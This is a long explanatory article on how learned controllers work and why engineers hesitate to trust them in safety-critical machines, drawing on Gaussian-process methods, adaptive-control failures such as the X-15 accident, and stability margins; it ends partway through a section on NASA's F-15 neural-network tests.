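# Learned controllers in safety-critical systems: why engineers hesitate and what evidence would justify relying on them

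## What is a learned controller, and what makes its task safety-critical?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. Cruise control, for example, reads the car's speed many times a second and adjusts the throttle accordingly. For most of the history of control engineering, engineers worked out the rule for turning measurements into commands by hand, starting from the physics of the machine. In a learned controller, that rule, or the model of the machine it is based on, comes from data. A computer adjusts the numbers in a formula or neural network until it fits recordings of the machine at work, or until the machine performs well in trials.

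Learned controllers are attractive because data can fill in what physical equations leave out. The equations describe a rigid arm well, for example, but not a tyre on loose gravel. But the flexibility that lets a controller learn from data also makes it hard to predict what it will do in situations the data doesn't cover. This matters more in an aircraft than in software that sorts photos, because a wrong action in an aircraft can kill people.

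### The control loop

An example from *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the standard vocabulary. A small car has to cross bumpy ground and reach a target without breaking a speed limit. The car and the ground together are the *plant*, the system being controlled. The *state* is the set of numbers that describe the car's situation at a given moment, here its position and speed. A *measurement* is a sensor reading of the state, usually with some noise. The *command* is the motor's forward or backward push, and a *disturbance* is anything else that moves the car, such as a gust or a loose stone.

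Engineers usually chop time into short steps, numbered k, and write

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)

u_k = π(x_k)

Here x is the state, u the command and w the disturbance. The function f represents the plant and gives the next state from the current state, command and disturbance. The function π is the controller, also called the *policy*. Where the sensors give only a partial or noisy view, π has to work from the measurement or from an estimate of the state. Substituting the second line into the first gives the *closed loop*, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k), w_k), in which each command affects the next state, which in turn affects the next command.

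A cost and a set of constraints also define the task. The cost, J, measures performance. For the car, J is the sum over all steps of five times the squared distance to the target plus one hundredth of the squared command, so it penalizes distance heavily and large commands lightly. The constraints specify what must not happen, which here is a speed above 0.6 in the example's units. The speed limit has to be a separate constraint because J has no term for speeding.

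### What can be learned

Engineers can learn the model of the plant, f, from data. They usually keep the equations they trust and fit the rest to data, so the full model is a known part plus a fitted part. For the car, the equations of motion on a slope are known but the shape of the ground isn't, so Schoellig and colleagues estimate it from noisy height readings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error bar for each prediction.

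An algorithm can also use data to set the *gains* of a conventional controller, the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts to a given error. The engineer chooses the controller's structure, and the algorithm tries different gains on the machine and scores the results. A controller typically has only a few gains, at most several tens.

Data can also supply the whole policy, π, usually as a neural network. Some recent robot policies that take in camera images and spoken or written instructions have billions of adjustable parameters. Such policies can handle a much wider range of tasks, but they lose some of the structure that lets engineers apply what they already know about a type of conventional controller to a tuned version of it. Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantees for a policy learned by trial and error without a model.

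Three methods come up again and again.

*Model predictive control* uses a model of the plant to plan the sequence of commands over a short horizon that minimizes an objective function while satisfying the constraints. It applies only the first command, then takes a new measurement and plans again.

*Reinforcement learning* runs a policy many times, in a simulator or on the machine, and scores what happens with a reward an engineer has defined. It then adjusts the policy to raise the total reward expected over time.

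*Imitation learning* fits a policy to recordings that pair each state with the command an expert gave in that state. The expert may be a person or another controller that is too slow to run on the machine.

Engineers freely combine these methods. Model predictive control is a conventional technique, but it becomes a learned controller when its model is learned, and engineers often train a fast network to imitate a slow predictive controller. The terrain car combines a learned model with predictive planning, and it shows how errors in the model can lead to bad plans. When the planner treated the learned terrain model as exact, the car broke the speed limit. Schoellig and colleagues then made the planner keep a margin of two standard deviations of the predicted speed, which eliminated the observed violations but raised the cost J. Adding measurements from a stretch of ground missing from the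 original data lowered the cost again.

### Frozen controllers and controllers that keep learning

Many learned controllers stop learning before they go to work. Training ends, the numbers stay fixed, and every copy runs the same rule from then on. Others go on adjusting themselves in service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses "learned AI" for the frozen sort and "learning AI" for the sort that keeps changing. (Many specialists say "offline" and "online" learning. The FAA avoids those words because people take "online" to mean connected to the Internet.)

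Engineers can examine a frozen system before anyone depends on it, but they can't examine every version of a system that changes as it runs. They would instead have to show that the learning process itself stays safe, which the FAA still regards as a research topic. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, doesn't cover online learning in its current guidance on machine learning. A manufacturer can still improve a frozen system by collecting data in service, retraining it and releasing a new version, so long as that version goes through the safety checks again.

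Control engineers already use controllers that adjust in service, though. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) contrasts robust control, which uses one fixed controller for every disturbance up to a stated size, with adaptive control, which re-estimates a limited set of unknown quantities while the machine runs. Adaptive control does this within equations whose form the engineer already knows, and adjusting a controller without that constraint is new.

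### Why errors compound

A controller's errors can affect the situations it faces later, because each command helps produce the next state. A program that sorts photographs, by contrast, can get one wrong without affecting the next. If it errs once in a hundred, it will make about ten errors in a thousand unrelated photographs.

The same inaccuracy in a policy can lead to very different total errors, depending on the control loop around it. Suppose a lane-keeping policy adds one centimetre of sideways error at every step, while the loop multiplies the existing error by a. The error in centimetres then follows e_{k+1} = a·e_k + 1, starting from zero. With a = 0.9, the loop removes a tenth of the existing error at each step, and the total never passes 10 centimetres. After 50 steps, the error reaches half a metre with a = 1 and more than 11 metres with a = 1.1.

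The error per step doesn't stay constant either. An imitation learner trains on the states its expert visited, and experts rarely drift towards the kerb. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a small error takes the robot to a state the demonstrations hardly cover, where the policy is less accurate and makes another error. The problem is as old as imitation learning, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of it back to 1988.

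A controller learned by imitation can fail even on a stable plant, one in which disturbances die away by themselves. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this can happen to any smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings alone, for some stable plants with stable experts. The policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. In their proof, the learner faces one of two possible plants, each with its own expert, and the recordings contain too little information to tell which. Sending no command would keep either plant steady but would imitate the expert poorly, while a policy that imitates well will destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a plant, commands of zero, and even random commands, did worse than the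 learned policies at first but better by the end.

When the choices are discrete, such as chess moves or words in a sentence, the corresponding growth is at most polynomial. Success at imitating text is therefore weak evidence that a learned controller can imitate a driver.

This is a constructed worst case, and there are ways to avoid it. Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies that commit to several commands at a time did better in their simulations, and they proved that plain imitation works if the expert's data spread widely enough around the intended path. Another remedy, a method called DAgger, runs the learned policy, collects the expert's correct commands for the states it reached, adds them to the data and retrains. If the plant itself may be unstable, as a balanced pole is, no method of learning from recordings avoids the exponential growth in general without well-spread data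 or further interaction.

### Distribution shift and the operational design domain

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those met in use. The control loop produces some of it, as described above, and the rest comes from changes such as snow, worn brakes, a replacement camera or a move to another city. According to EASA's glossary, data from a different time, and possibly from different conditions or another environment, are likely to fall outside the training distribution. By that standard a little shift is normal, but it is hard to know how much a given controller can tolerate.

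Engineers limit the problem by stating in advance the conditions in which a system is meant to work, including places, weather, speeds and traffic. These conditions make up its *operational design domain*. EASA took its definition from SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, and wants the ranges of the conditions recorded, along with how often they occur and how they depend on one another. One of its examples is a landing aid from the company Daedalean that uses a camera to find the runway. The system is for hard-surface runways, by day, in weather clear enough to fly by sight. The parameters include altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, and the brightness and contrast of the image. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared domain, so the declaration also determines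 what the evidence must cover.

A domain can miss relevant conditions if its list of parameters is incomplete. EASA uses the word "novelty" for data that lie inside every stated range but should have counted as outside the domain, because the list lacked a parameter. For example, if an unusual style of runway paint confused the network and no parameter covered paint, the approach would count as normal until somebody noticed.

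### Where the learned part sits, and what is at stake

In cars and aircraft, the learned part often handles perception or planning, while conventional software controls the actuators. In Daedalean's system, a neural network locates the runway in each image, and ordinary software converts that into a position and filters it over time. The filtering also helps keep errors from building up exponentially from one image to the next. Boeing's experimental taxiing system, another of EASA's cases, recognises the taxiway centreline and obstacles and follows a planned route, and the aircraft's existing control systems translate its commands into thrust, braking and steering. Many driverless cars have a similar division, with networks that identify road users and propose a path, and a conventional controller that keeps the car on it. This limits what the learned part controls directly, but its mistakes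 can still cause harm because a good steering controller will accurately follow a bad path. In some robots, such as racing drones and four-legged walkers, policies trained by reinforcement learning control the motors much more directly.

A task is *safety-critical* when a failure in it can kill or seriously injure someone. In aviation, the FAA classes failures in transport aircraft as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without safety effect. The worse the class, the rarer the failure has to be and the more rigorous the development. The class depends on the function and its setting, whatever technology carries it out. In EASA's landing case, the system can contribute to failures up to hazardous when it serves as a display for the pilot, but if the same network were linked to the autopilot, the analysis would have to consider worse failures.

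Control theorists often use "safe" more narrowly, to mean that the system's state and the controller's commands stay within specified constraints. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the design only encourages by penalising violations. Even the strictest kind protects people only to the extent that the designers specified the right constraints.

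Support for a claim of safety can be empirical or formal. Empirical evidence comes from running the system, in the world or in simulation, and recording how often it succeeds or fails. For example, the terrain car might keep to its speed limit on each of a thousand crossings. Nobody has to understand why it did, but the result applies only to conditions like those of the trials, and a thousand clean runs can't rule out a failure that occurs once in a million. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a property holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. For the car, a proof might show that the speed never exceeds 0.6 if the slope estimate is never wrong by more than a given amount and the motor delivers the commanded push. Such a proof covers crossings that no tester thought to try, but it doesn't cover ground steeper than the assumption allows. Brunke and colleagues insist that safety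 guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. An engineer therefore has to take measurements to check whether the real ground fits the assumption.

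## How can a controller be learned from little data, and what does that leave unknown?

Each trial on a real machine takes time, wears the hardware and, early in training, may end in a crash. Engineers have therefore worked on *data efficiency*, which means learning a task with little interaction with the plant. The best methods need only seconds or minutes of running, but they assume a lot about the plant or the controller in advance. Those assumptions also matter when estimating how often the learned controller will fail.

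### Learning a model from seconds of motion

A classic example is PILCO ("probabilistic inference for learning control"). Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) applied it to a cart that runs along a track with a pendulum hanging from it. The controller has to swing the pendulum up and balance it in the middle of the track by pushing the cart sideways with at most 10 newtons. The method starts without equations of motion or demonstrations.

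It begins with random pushes. The computer records the state and command at each moment and how much the state had changed by the next. It then fits a Gaussian process to these transitions, one for each of the four state variables. Write z for a state and command taken together. At a new z, the predicted change has mean m and variance v:

m(z) = k_zᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(z) = k(z, z) − k_zᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_z

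Here y is the column of n recorded changes. The function k, called the *kernel*, sets how similar the changes at two points are expected to be. K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between all pairs of recorded points, k_z is the column of kernel values between the recorded points and the new one, and k(z, z) is the variance at the new point before any data are recorded. σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix, so adding σ²I to K adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry. The raised T turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse.

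For a single input, Deisenroth and Rasmussen's kernel is k(z, z′) = s² exp(−(z − z′)² / 2ℓ²). The length-scale ℓ sets how far a measurement's influence reaches, and s² is the variance before any data are seen. The computer chooses the values of the *hyperparameters* ℓ, s and σ that make the recorded data most probable.

In a made-up case with s = 1, ℓ = 1, σ = 0.1 and a single recorded change of 0.5, the prediction at the recorded point is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. One unit away, it is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Three units away, it is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1.00, which is practically what the model would give with no data.

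The computer next chains these one-step predictions into a trajectory. After the first step the state is no longer a single point, because the prediction came with an error bar, so the second step has to start from a spread of possible states. A bell curve passed through a curved function comes out as some other shape. PILCO replaces that shape with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance (an approximation known as *moment matching*) and carries on. For one state variable x, with predicted change Δ, the update is

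μ_t = μ_{t−1} + μ_Δ

Σ_t = Σ_{t−1} + Σ_Δ + 2 cov(x_{t−1}, Δ)

where μ is a mean and Σ a variance. Feedback enters through the covariance. If the policy pushes the state back whenever it strays, high values of x go with negative changes, the covariance is negative and the predicted spread can shrink.

Each predicted state then gets a cost, c(x) = 1 − exp(−d²/σ_c²), where d is the distance from the target and σ_c sets how quickly the cost rises with distance. The cost is 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away. The policy's score is the expected cost summed over the trajectory. Because every step has a formula, the computer can calculate how the score would change with each of the policy's 305 parameters, and it adjusts them until the score stops improving. The cart doesn't move during these calculations. It then runs one trial with the new policy, the new transitions are added to the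 old ones, and the cycle repeats, starting with fitting the model.

Far from the target, the cost levels off close to 1. A wide spread of predicted states there is more likely than a narrow one to include some low-cost states, so the search favours actions with uncertain outcomes. This helps learning, because the cart visits places where data are thin, but a controller should not favour uncertain outcomes near a person or a cliff edge.

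On the real cart, the whole process took a handful of trials and 17.5 seconds of motion. Deisenroth and Rasmussen estimate that this was at least ten times less than any earlier method had needed to learn the task from scratch. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) also describes a $370 robot arm that stacked foam blocks. The arm couldn't report its own joint positions, so a depth camera tracked the block in its gripper. The arm learned a separate controller for each block, and each controller took 50 seconds of interaction.

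The controller's success depended heavily on the model's error bars. In a simulated version of the cart task, Deisenroth and colleagues had a success rate of 94.52% with the full model and 0% when they kept the mean and discarded the variance. Random pushes rarely bring the pendulum near upright, so early planning has to extrapolate, and without error bars the computer relies on extrapolations that are close to arbitrary. An approximation that required less computation but moderately understated the predicted spread cut success from about 95% to about 83%.

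Later comparisons, also on simulated carts, show how much such figures depend on the set-up. In *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017), PILCO found a working policy after about 16 seconds of interaction, and another method, Black-DROPS, after about 20. But *Model-based Policy Search for Partially Measurable Systems* (2021) reports a success rate of 42% for PILCO after five trials, against 100% for a variant called MC-PILCO. That paper's simulation used the same masses, pole length and friction as Deisenroth and colleagues' simulation.

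### Tuning a few gains

There is much less to learn when only the gains of a conventional controller are missing. *Bayesian optimisation* searches for them by treating the closed loop as a black box. It also uses a Gaussian process, but this one predicts the cost of a whole run, J(θ), from the gains, θ. After each run, the algorithm refits the model and picks the next gains to try. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple rule for picking them, which is to take the θ with the lowest value of μ(θ) − βσ(θ). This favours gains whose predicted cost μ is low or whose uncertainty σ is high, and β sets the balance between the two.

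Schoellig and colleagues give an example in which an algorithm tunes one gain in a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The algorithm tries to minimize the average, over a 30-second experiment, of ten times the absolute tracking error plus the absolute command. For each new experiment, it chooses the gain with the largest predicted improvement over the best so far. It found a near-optimal gain after five experiments, or two and a half minutes of balancing.

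Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which the algorithm tuned a physical machine. The studies from 2025 include a soft four-legged robot, a metal-printing process and precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry. The largest groups were walking or crawling robots, with 28 studies, and laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small drones, with 26, while only five studies were automotive. The vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters.

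Most of the efficiency comes from that small number. By choosing the structure, the engineer has already determined how the controller handles the machine's motion, so the algorithm only has to find a good fixed setting. The structure also limits how well the controller can perform, and designing it takes expertise that the number of trials doesn't include.

### Learning from vast simulated experience

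Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters as its policy. Without a model, it typically needs millions of interactions, where Bayesian optimisation may need tens. Few machines would survive that many interactions, so engineers usually train the policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the real machine. They often vary the simulated conditions during training, which helps the policy tolerate differences between the simulator and the machine. But reinforcement learning can find policies that nobody knew how to write down, and on some complex tasks, such as handling objects by sight, it often does better than classical control.

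Schoellig and colleagues also tabulate the closed-loop guarantees that go with each family of methods. The table below gives a selection in plainer words.

| Method | Source of the data | Closed-loop guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model fitted by regression | Recorded states and commands | Stability and constraint satisfaction despite bounded errors, or constraint satisfaction with a stated probability |
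| Neural-network model of the plant | Recorded states and commands | Stability, given limits on how sharply the network's output can change |
| Gaussian process model of the plant | Recorded states and commands | Constraint satisfaction with a stated probability; stability and worst-case safety under further conditions |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Trials plus practice on a learned model; typically fewer trials than without one | Safety through added mathematical conditions or filters; some versions only penalise violations |
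| Model-free reinforcement learning | Very many trials, often simulated | None intrinsic |
| Imitation learning | An expert's commands in each state | Constraint satisfaction despite copying errors, through safety margins or corrected commands |
| Bayesian optimisation of gains | A few runs, directly on hardware | Those of the chosen controller structure; the tuning can also respect constraints |

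The guarantees depend on the structure that engineers supply and have little to do with the amount of data. Bayesian optimisation uses the fewest runs and can offer strong guarantees, but these come from the controller the engineer chose and would hold equally for gains set by hand. Model-free reinforcement learning uses the most data and offers no guarantees of its own. PILCO used a probabilistic model but had no proof that its policy would keep the pendulum upright.

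### Why quick learning doesn't shorten the test

Learning the cart task from 17.5 seconds of data and measuring how often the controller fails are different statistical problems, so quick learning doesn't show that the controller is trustworthy. A Gaussian process can learn quickly because its kernel assumes that neighbouring states behave alike, so each measurement also informs predictions about nearby states that were never visited. Estimating a failure rate from trials requires running the finished controller and counting failures, and the smoothness assumption doesn't help with a fault that hasn't occurred yet.

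Suppose something on the track makes the cart stick about once per hour of running. The chance of this happening during a given 17.5 seconds is about one in 200. If it happens once in a thousand hours, the chance is about one in 200,000. The learned model would then almost certainly contain nothing about sticking, and the policy would not have been trained to recover from it.

The training objective wouldn't help much with rare failures either. PILCO and Bayesian optimisation both minimise an average, the expected cost. In PILCO the cost of each step can't exceed 1, so a failure in one trial out of a million raises a policy's expected cost by at most a millionth of the maximum. A policy with that failure could therefore score almost the same as an otherwise identical policy without it. A designer could assign the failure a much higher cost, but this would only help if the data included the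 failure or the model predicted it.

In Deisenroth and Rasmussen's simulations, PILCO learned to balance a robotic unicycle in about 20 trials, or roughly 30 seconds of riding. They then tested the policy in 1,000 runs, fifty times as many trials as it took to learn, and about 93% succeeded. Some of the failures began so far off balance that the motors lacked the torque to recover. With 1,000 runs, the sampling error on the success rate is about 1.6 percentage points either way, which is small enough to measure a failure rate of one in fourteen. Measuring much rarer failures takes many more runs, and the number of failure-free hours needed depends on the target failure rate, regardless of how the controller was made.

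Another reason training data make poor test data is that they come mostly from policies other than the final one. Most of PILCO's 17.5 seconds of data came from random pushes and policies it later replaced, so at best only the last trial tested the final policy. The millions of interactions in reinforcement learning likewise come from a long series of earlier policies, which often took random actions on purpose. Those interactions also took place in a simulator, where the only rare events are the ones somebody programmed.

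When a controller can be learned from little data, engineers may be able to fix each problem as it appears by collecting a little data in the new condition and retraining. This is an advantage in development, but someone has to encounter the new condition first, and the old controller's test results apply to the retrained one only if there is reason to think the two behave alike.

### How an error bar can be wrong

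PILCO's success depended on its error bars, so it matters when they can be trusted. The recorded changes, y, don't appear in the formula for the variance, v(z) = k(z, z) − k_zᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_z. Once the hyperparameters are fixed, the width of the error bar at z depends only on where the measurements were taken. The recorded changes can affect the width only through the choice of hyperparameters, so a bad choice makes the error bars bad everywhere.

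In the one-measurement case above, suppose the true length-scale is 1 but the model uses 10. Three units from the only measurement, the standard deviation is then 0.31 instead of 1.00, and the predicted change is 0.47 instead of 0.01. The standard deviation is smaller without any new data, because the longer length-scale extends the measurement's influence to a place where it doesn't apply.

Schoellig and colleagues show the same effect on the bumpy ground their small car crosses, a stretch of which they left unmeasured. A Gaussian process with well-fitted hyperparameters correctly gave a wide uncertainty band over the gap. With the wrong hyperparameters, it predicted the ground inaccurately and gave too narrow a band.

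Small data sets make this mistake more likely, because the computer has to estimate the hyperparameters from the same few points. Stenger and colleagues warn that such estimates can be poor early on and can contradict what engineers know, for instance by greatly underestimating the noise. They recommend steering the estimates towards plausible ranges, which helps if the engineer has judged those ranges correctly.

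The usual assumption that measurement errors are independent draws from one bell curve can also fail. If 100 readings of the same height each have an independent error of about 1 centimetre, their average is accurate to about 1 millimetre. If the sensor sits 1 centimetre too high, averaging doesn't remove that error because all 100 readings share it, but the model's estimated uncertainty is still about 1 millimetre. Occasional wild readings can also distort the fit, because a bell curve makes them nearly impossible and the fit shifts towards them to compensate.

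PILCO can also understate its uncertainty when it predicts a trajectory, because it treats the model's errors at different steps as independent. A model that has the friction wrong will tend to err in the same direction at every step. Over 25 steps, independent errors of one unit typically add up to about 5 units, while identical ones add up to 25. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge this problem. However, PILCO's moment matching usually overstates uncertainty, and in their simulations the predicted spreads were mostly wide enough.

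### Can a model show where its data run out?

Defenders of these methods can reasonably reply that nobody needs data on every rare condition if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its 95% bands contain the true outcome about 95% of the time. Wide error bars would then indicate unfamiliar conditions, and the controller could respond by slowing down or handing over control. The cart experiment supports this, since learning failed completely without the variance. So does a robot-arm experiment that Deisenroth and colleagues recall, in which PILCO found paths around obstacles without hitting any of them, even during training.

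One version of Bayesian optimisation is meant to keep every trial safe. Besides the objective being optimised, it models a quantity that must stay under a limit, such as a temperature or an overshoot. It tries only gains for which the prediction plus β standard deviations stays under the limit. Theory gives a β that makes this safe with high probability, but the guarantee requires the correct kernel and a known bound on how complicated the unknown function can be.

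Stenger and colleagues found that most applications set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. They note that this often voids the guarantee, though the behaviour may still be usefully cautious. Versions of the method have run on drones, drive systems and legged robots. Wischnewski and colleagues, working on autonomous racing in 2019, reported safety violations and traced them to wrong hyperparameters. Many teams now fix the hyperparameters beforehand, but it isn't clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function. Another version replaces the kernel assumption with a known limit on how steeply the function can change, but that limit is also hard to establish.

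Good calibration on ordinary data does not show that a model's error bands are right at the extremes. If the errors follow a bell curve, a band of two standard deviations misses about one outcome in 22, and a band of three misses about one in 370. An engineer can check those figures with a modest data set. Checking a band that should miss once in a million takes millions of predictions with known outcomes. A machine that makes ten predictions a second produces a million in 28 hours, but successive predictions share the same weather, load and wear, so they amount to far fewer than a million independent checks. Without enough independent data, the claim about the extremes depends on the assumption that the errors follow a bell curve.

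The reply works best for gaps in the inputs the model has, when the kernel and noise are roughly right. It doesn't cover conditions that the inputs leave out. The terrain model's only input is the car's position, so after rain washes out a stretch the car has often measured, the model will give the same narrow band there as before. A new measurement would shift the predicted height, but it would also make the band narrower still, however surprising the reading, unless someone refits the hyperparameters.

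## Why do engineers hesitate to rely on learned controllers?

Control engineers had trouble with self-adjusting controllers decades before anyone put a neural network in an aircraft. The early systems adjusted only a few gains, so engineers can trace exactly what went wrong. Neural networks can have some of the same faults, and they bring further problems because nobody can read the rule they follow from their weights.

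### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, some of them to the edge of space. Control surfaces have much less effect in thin air, so a gain that suits one altitude can be badly wrong at another. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three aircraft, while an adaptive system, the MH-96, set them automatically on the third, the X-15-3.

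A high gain makes an aircraft follow the pilot's commands closely, but too high a gain makes it oscillate. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) explains that the MH-96 measured the oscillation in its own output at the frequencies where instability was likely to begin. It lowered the gain when the oscillation passed a threshold and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain close to the highest value the aircraft could tolerate. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry.

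On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up for its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs what happened. Starting one minute after launch, electrical arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the aircraft slowly yawed away from its heading. Just under four minutes after launch, Adams reported that he was in a spin. He came out of it half a minute later, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

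Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they place the main causes earlier: management had not required environmental testing of the experimental equipment, and neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to the control problems. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. The contributing factors they list include the MH-96's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, which engineers already knew about, and Adams's failure to disengage it when he switched to another control stick. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

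As of 2014, the X-15 Flight 3-65 accident was the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). Few crewed vehicles have had such a system, so that record is weak evidence of how dangerous these systems are.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft crashed, but it completed the manoeuvre when they used a modern adaptive controller. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have landed safely with such a controller. That conclusion is too strong because they tested only one assumed fault, in a model that did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. NASA did not abandon adaptive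 control, however. According to its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive control design for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

### How adaptation can destabilise a loop

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had designed adaptive controllers that had one, but Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the proofs depended on the designer knowing the plant's *relative degree*, which determines how fast its response falls off at high frequencies. Nobody knows this number exactly for a real machine, because every physical system has some fast behaviour that the model leaves out, such as structural bending or actuator lag.

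In their simplest example, the designer believes that the output y obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u, where u is the command. The controller is

u = k_r r + k_y y

where r is the reference input. A reference model gives the output y_m that the designer would like to see. The adaptive rule changes each gain in proportion to the error times the signal which that gain multiplies:

e = y − y_m

dk_y/dt = −e·y

dk_r/dt = −e·r

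The simulated plant also had a fast, heavily damped lag that the designer's model left out. If r is zero and the measured output has a constant offset, e equals the measured y because the reference model's output is zero, and the rule becomes dk_y/dt = −e². Since e² is never negative, k_y can only fall, and the feedback keeps getting stronger as long as any error remains. In the simulation, the output seemed settled for a long time while k_y drifted, and then the system went unstable.

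In the designer's model, stronger feedback of this kind can never cause instability. But with the lag included, a standard stability calculation shows that the loop becomes unstable when k_y, which started at −0.65, falls below about −17.

With a constant reference input, a sinusoidal disturbance caused the same drift at every frequency that Rohrs and colleagues tried. A smaller disturbance only delayed instability. The time to instability varied with the inverse square of the disturbance's amplitude, so halving the amplitude roughly quadrupled the time. The researchers also found that the system became unstable faster when the reference input oscillated at the frequency where the plant's lag turned corrective feedback into reinforcement.

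In a 1983 report, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that such algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods unless somebody fixed this. The 1985 version was milder and allowed them where backup controllers or other "safety nets" could guarantee stability. In a commentary printed with it, the control theorist Karl Åström explained that a constant reference input doesn't contain enough information to determine both gains. All the pairs of gains along a line fit equally well, and disturbances push the gains along that line. Several practical systems already dealt with this by checking how informative the signals were and switching off adaptation when they carried too little information.

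Another remedy is to keep the gains within a preset range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that this keeps all signals bounded for a certain class of unmodelled dynamics, and demonstrates it on Rohrs's example. The engineer still has to know enough about the missing dynamics to choose the range. *Safe Learning and Control with 𝓛1-Adaptation* (Hovakimyan, 2021) describes a later family of adaptive controllers with guaranteed robustness margins. Test pilots have flown these controllers on a Learjet and an F-16, and a manufacturer of marine autopilots sells them. So the problem Rohrs found has workable solutions for adaptive controllers with a known structure.

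### Gain and phase margins

For a fixed controller, engineers normally guard against dynamics missing from the model with two numbers, the gain margin and the phase margin. If an engineer cuts the loop at one point and sends in a sine wave, the wave travels through the controller and plant and returns to the cut with a different size and some delay. Feedback is supposed to oppose errors, but a delay of half a cycle makes it reinforce them. If the wave also returns at its original size, the oscillation can sustain itself.

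The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop's gain could rise before this happens. The *phase margin* is the extra delay, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop could tolerate at the frequency where the wave comes back at its original size. With k_y fixed at −0.65 in Rohrs's example, the gain margin is about 26 (17 divided by 0.65) and the phase margin is about 134 degrees. Designers of flight controls often require at least a factor of 2 and 45 degrees, so this controller is very conservative.

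Margins are useful because they cover errors that nobody has identified. An engineer doesn't have to know whether a valve will be slow or a load heavier than expected, as long as the effect on the loop's gain or delay stays within the margin. When gain and delay change at once, the separate margins can be misleading, so engineers use a combined measure called the *disk margin*.

These calculations apply to linear controllers, in which doubling the input doubles the output. Adaptive controllers aren't linear, because their gains depend on past signals. The loop in Rohrs's example began with a gain margin of 26, and the adaptive rule used up all of it. Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues conclude in *Stability and Performance Metrics for Adaptive Flight Control* that the existing verification metrics don't apply to adaptive controllers. Engineers can still approximate the system as linear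 over a short period. Nguyen and Boskovic used such an approximation in *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control* and found that adapting faster can reduce the phase margin.

A frozen neural policy doesn't drift, but it is nonlinear, so its gain can vary with the state. Suppose such a policy replaces k_y in Rohrs's example. If its output changes by 2 units for each unit of y near the target, the gain margin there is about 8.5. If the slope reaches 20 in some narrow range of y, small oscillations in that range will grow, and a measurement near the target won't reveal this. An engineer can calculate a margin at any chosen state, but a policy with dozens of inputs has too many states to check one by one. For a policy that works from camera images, it isn't clear what a 10% increase in gain would mean.

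Researchers have trained neural-network controllers under constraints that guarantee a disk margin, a measure much like traditional stability margins. But the method needs a mathematical model of the plant and solves an extra optimisation problem after each training step.

### NASA's neural network on an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA tested neural networks on a heavily modified F-15. The networks added corrections to a conventional flight controller, and their weights changed in flight. The aim was to keep the aircraft responding like a reference model after damage or a failure. The engineers included two protections against the kind of drift that Rohrs found. According to Bosworth's slides on the project, the learning rule had dead zones, where small errors didn't change the weights, and the weights had fixed limits.

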